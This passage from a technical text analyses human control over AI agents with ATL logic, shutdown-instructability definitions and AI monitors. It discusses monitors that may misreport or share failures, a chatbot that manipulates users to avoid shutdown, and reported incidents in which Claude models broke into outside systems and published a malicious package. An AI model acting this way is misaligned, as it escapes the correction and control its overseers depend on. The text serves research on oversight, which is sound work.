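The correction formula assumes that H sees the state and can act immediately, any number of times. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar point about human oversight in general: a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have the causal influence to do so. In each row of this table, some move still clears the jam, but H can no longer guarantee correction.

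| H must also | Change to the server | Why correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| know that there is a jam | a jam looks like idle to H, and a reset in idle disables the server for good | no single move is right in both states |
| know which move clears it | two kinds of jam look alike, and each needs a different key | H has to guess |
| act in time | a jam crashes the server after three steps, and H gets a turn only every tenth step | the server may crash before H's turn |
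| afford it | each reset uses one unit of a fixed budget | *a* and *b* can cause one jam more than H can pay for |

The first two rows require uniform strategies under the subjective reading. In the first row, H's uncertainty matters only because an unnecessary reset does damage. If unnecessary resets were harmless, H could reset at every step and clear every jam without noticing any of them.

For the third row, the formula inside the brackets becomes jam → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬crashed U idle). *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to override agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. An automatic kill switch would be fast enough, but somebody has to specify in advance what triggers it, which is hard when agents act in unfamiliar situations.

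H may not even have a single event to react to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that produce streams of small actions, each nearly harmless, whose combined effect can be severe. If *a* deletes one line of a log at every step, no step looks like a jam, but the log may be useless after a thousand steps. To write a correction formula for this case, the modeller has to add a counter to the state and choose the count at which H should step in.

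### Why "the AI agents cannot force harm" is too weak

Safety requirements often say that someone is unable to do something. Jamroga and Tabatabaei (2016), in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, call a system "effectively secure" if attackers have no strategy that is certain to violate its goal. For the server, the corresponding formula is ¬⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F harm, which means that for every joint strategy of *a* and *b*, some behaviour by everyone else avoids harm. The formula can be true even if nobody knows what that behaviour is or chooses it.

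Suppose that harm occurs when a jam lasts longer than one step. In idle on the original server, the inability claim and two stronger claims have these truth values:

| Claim | Formula | True? |
|---|---|---|
| harm never occurs | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬harm | no, because H might not reset |
| H can always prevent harm | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬harm | yes, by resetting at once |
| *a* and *b* cannot force harm | ¬⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F harm | yes |

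Each claim implies the ones below it, but not the ones above. The last two can be far apart. Suppose that at every step *a* can send a forbidden command through one of two channels, and H can simultaneously block one channel. H cannot guarantee that the command never gets through, because *a* might pick the open channel, and *a* cannot guarantee that it ever does, because H might guess right every time. If *a* chooses by tossing a fair coin each time, the probability that at least one of ten attempts gets through is more than 0.999. Yet it is still true that *a* cannot force the command through, and this would remain true even if *a* kept trying forever.

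Jamroga and Tabatabaei give the example of a telephone bank that asks callers for their mother's maiden name. If a customer's blog reveals her mother's name, an attacker has a strategy that is sure to work. If it reveals only her grandmother's name, the attacker still has to guess her mother's, so the system counts as effectively secure. The definition separates the dangerous leak from the harmless one, as intended, but it doesn't measure the risk that remains. Their model has only two possible names, so a guess would work half the time if both were equally likely.

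### Honest and dishonest AI agents

The same weakness affects one of the few studies that apply ATL* to networks of AI agents. In *social explainable AI*, each person has an AI assistant that learns from local data and exchanges what it has learned with other people's assistants. *Towards Modelling and Verification of Social Explainable AI* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Sidoruk, 2023) represents assistants that gather data, train a machine-learning model and pass it round a ring. In this study, when an assistant accepts a neighbour's model, the quality of its own model becomes the higher of the two models' qualities.

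They added an intruder of one of two kinds. A "man in the middle" intercepts models and passes them to other assistants, while an "impersonator" takes an assistant's place and lies about the quality of its model. With the model checker STV, they then asked whether the intruder can guarantee that, whenever the assistants have shared their models,

1. *every* honest assistant's model has at most quality k;
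2. *at least one* honest assistant's model has at most quality k.

The answer to the first question was no and the answer to the second was yes, for both kinds of intruder and up to five agents. The largest model had 94 million states and 624 million transitions, and each check on it took about seven hours. With six agents, the program reached its eight-hour limit.

The first answer means only that, whatever the intruder does, the other agents *might* behave in a way that produces a good model. The honest assistants in this study may also skip data gathering and training, so the answer does not support Kurpiewski and colleagues' conclusion that the design guarantees at least one good model despite the attacks.

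A follow-up by Jamroga, Kim and Kurpiewski, *Scalable Verification of Social Explainable AI by Variable Abstraction* (2024), supports this objection. They built more detailed models and checked whether the average quality eventually rises above zero on every path. This property failed in every case they studied, even without an attacker. When they required it only if all the assistants learn flawlessly, it held in models with up to nine agents. They used purely temporal formulas because strategic ones had limited the earlier study to very simple models. Neither study includes a human agent, so neither tests human control.

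### Who is on the human side?

"H" may stand for several people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs, developers who watch for long-term changes and retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce rules. An engineer who can read the server's log and an operator who has the keys can clear a jam together, but only if they can talk to each other in time.

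The human side increasingly includes AI. Suppose H cannot tell the two kinds of jam apart, but an AI monitor N can, and N sends H a report. Then ⟨⟨H,N⟩⟩F idle is true in either jam, because N can report truthfully and H can use the right key. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F idle is false, because N might send the wrong report or none.

Putting N in the coalition assumes that N will do its part. This is reasonable if N is a short, verified program, and the modeller could then write N's behaviour into the model's rules and leave it no choices. If N is a monitor built on a language model, whether it will do its part is a large part of the problem, and the assumption leaves that out. If N runs on the same AI model as *a* and *b*, the cautious choice is to count all three as H's opponents.

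More monitors help only if H knows how to use them. With two monitors, ⟨⟨H,N₁⟩⟩F idle and ⟨⟨H,N₂⟩⟩F idle may both be true, yet H has to guess again when the reports disagree. With three, H can follow the majority, which works as long as at most one report is wrong, but three copies of one AI model may well make the same mistake.

A large coalition's ability also doesn't show that H has any power. The program M from the section on neural networks can prevent jams by holding back requests, so ⟨⟨M⟩⟩G¬jam is true, and so is ⟨⟨H,M⟩⟩G¬jam, even if H can do nothing. Anyone who wants to call this human control should also require that H, acting alone, can overrule M or switch it off.

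### Having control and using it

H may be able to clear every jam but be asleep when one happens. Gaube and colleagues cite studies in which overseers failed to notice errors or to intervene effectively. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that Green studied 41 oversight policies and concluded that they make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

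A formula about informed ability would be false if people lacked the means, which would reveal the problem. If they have the means but may not use them, the specification has to change. The modeller can replace H's free choice with a description of what H will probably do, such as "H resets a jam within three steps with probability 0.95", and calculate how often harm occurs, though the result is only as reliable as the description. Or the designer can make safety independent of H. If the server resets itself after two steps in jam, then ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(jam → F idle) is true whether or not H is awake.

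People are also imperfect strategists, which is why the size of a strategy is limited. On the original server, H needs only a strategy of size 2, "jam: reset; ⊤: none". With two keys and an inspect move, the strategy "shows_1: key 1; shows_2: key 2; jam: inspect; ⊤: none" has size 4. An operator could learn either list in a minute. But size measures how complicated a plan is, not how likely a tired operator is to get even a simple plan wrong.

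Influence is harder to deal with. If *a* persuades H that jams are harmless, H still has the reset move, so the correction formula is still true. Adding the knowledge operator doesn't capture the problem, because an agent can only *know* what is true, and H's belief is false. H may also come to want something different, but the formula contains only the goal the modeller wrote down.

### Carey and Everitt's definitions

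Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, include the human's behaviour and interests in the definition of control. They use a causal model of a single decision, in which an AI system acts, a human either asks it to shut down or doesn't, and the system responds. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might influence the user's decision to leave, or open a new window after the user has closed the first.

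They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human were to request a shutdown, the system would certainly shut down, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the system makes sure that the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what the human can observe, letting it continue has a lower expected value for the human than stopping it.
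- **Caution:** shutting the system down has an expected value of at least zero for the human, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a system's expected value for the human is never negative. When stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the system to stop, and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is acceptable because the system is cautious.

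For example, suppose the human can tell apart two equally likely situations. If the system continues, the human gains 4 in the first and loses 10 in the second. If a shutdown is worth 0, the human stops the system in the second situation, and the expected value is 2. Now suppose the system has made itself so indispensable that a shutdown is worth −20. A vigilant human then lets it continue in both situations, and the expected value falls to −3. The definition therefore needs caution as well as obedience and vigilance.

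The ATL formula for correction has no counterpart to caution. If a reset cleared the jam but erased all the data on the server, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X idle would still be true. The modeller can rule this out by writing ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(idle ∧ ¬data_lost), but only after thinking of data loss as a possibility. Vigilance concerns whether H uses the ability, and whether the AI has interfered with H's judgement. It is also a property of a particular AI system and a particular human, whereas an ATL guarantee covers everything the AI agents could do. ATL can describe many agents over many steps, while Carey and Everitt's model covers a single decision.

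They also ask whether the human would still be in control after a change of mind. A system is *non-obstructive* if, after such a change, the human would be at least as well off as with a shutdown. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction for all changes that leave the human vigilant. A system that stops at the right times can still fail to be non-obstructive. For example, one version of the chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks, but stops exactly when it should because it works out the user's real values. If the user came to want only to be obeyed, this chatbot would be worse than a shutdown.

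The definition has gaps, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge. A system could satisfy the definition and still manipulate someone about matters other than shutdown if it did enough good. For instance, it could cure cancer while talking its user into giving it more computing power. Vigilance requires constant supervision and must hold with probability 1. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true values, and a designer who could write those down would have much less need for a system that takes instructions.

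Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects to this dependence on known values and proposes an agent with five goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent always waits for the human's decision when it can, but the proof that it also benefits the human assumes vigilance and caution. Nayebi also shows that, in general, an agent that accepts correction can still do harm on average, and that an agent can resist correction even if it does good on average. If an attacker can modify the agent arbitrarily, no algorithm can decide whether the modified agent will ever resist correction, although it is possible to check a limited number of steps.

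Other definitions differ on what an AI system may do before it stops. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker one that lets a system resist for a while, and even influence the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. In the server example, this is like replacing X idle with F idle. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the requirements depend on the circumstances. It also allows a system to *encourage* people to shut it down, which may be right if carrying on would lead to catastrophe.

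### Moves missing from the model

A formula about control covers only the moves in the formal model. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes a case where the decisive moves would have been easy to leave out. In a series of security tests, Anthropic's Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four incidents across seven test runs, the models broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. One model published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

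Suppose someone had modelled these tests as a concurrent game structure, trusting that the environment was closed. The structure would have had no move for uploading a package and no state in which an AI model had entered an outside system. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬outside would have been true in this structure, whatever the AI's motives or abilities, but the real tests would have violated it.

The structure might also have overstated what the human side could see. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company found the first three incidents by going back over old transcripts. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. Because Anthropic found all four after the fact, nobody could have corrected anything at the next step.

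Giving H's opponents an extra move can remove guarantees that H has, but never add new ones. A modeller who is unsure whether an AI agent can make a move should therefore include that move in the model. But if the model lets the agent do anything, H can guarantee nothing, because the agent can also disable the reset button.

A less drastic solution is to make the assumption part of the model by adding a proposition, closed, and a move by the environment that can make it false. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬outside is then false, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(G closed → G¬outside) can still be true. Anthropic's assessment has this conditional form, since the company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A model checker can verify the conditional, but somebody has to test the network to find out whether the environment is closed.
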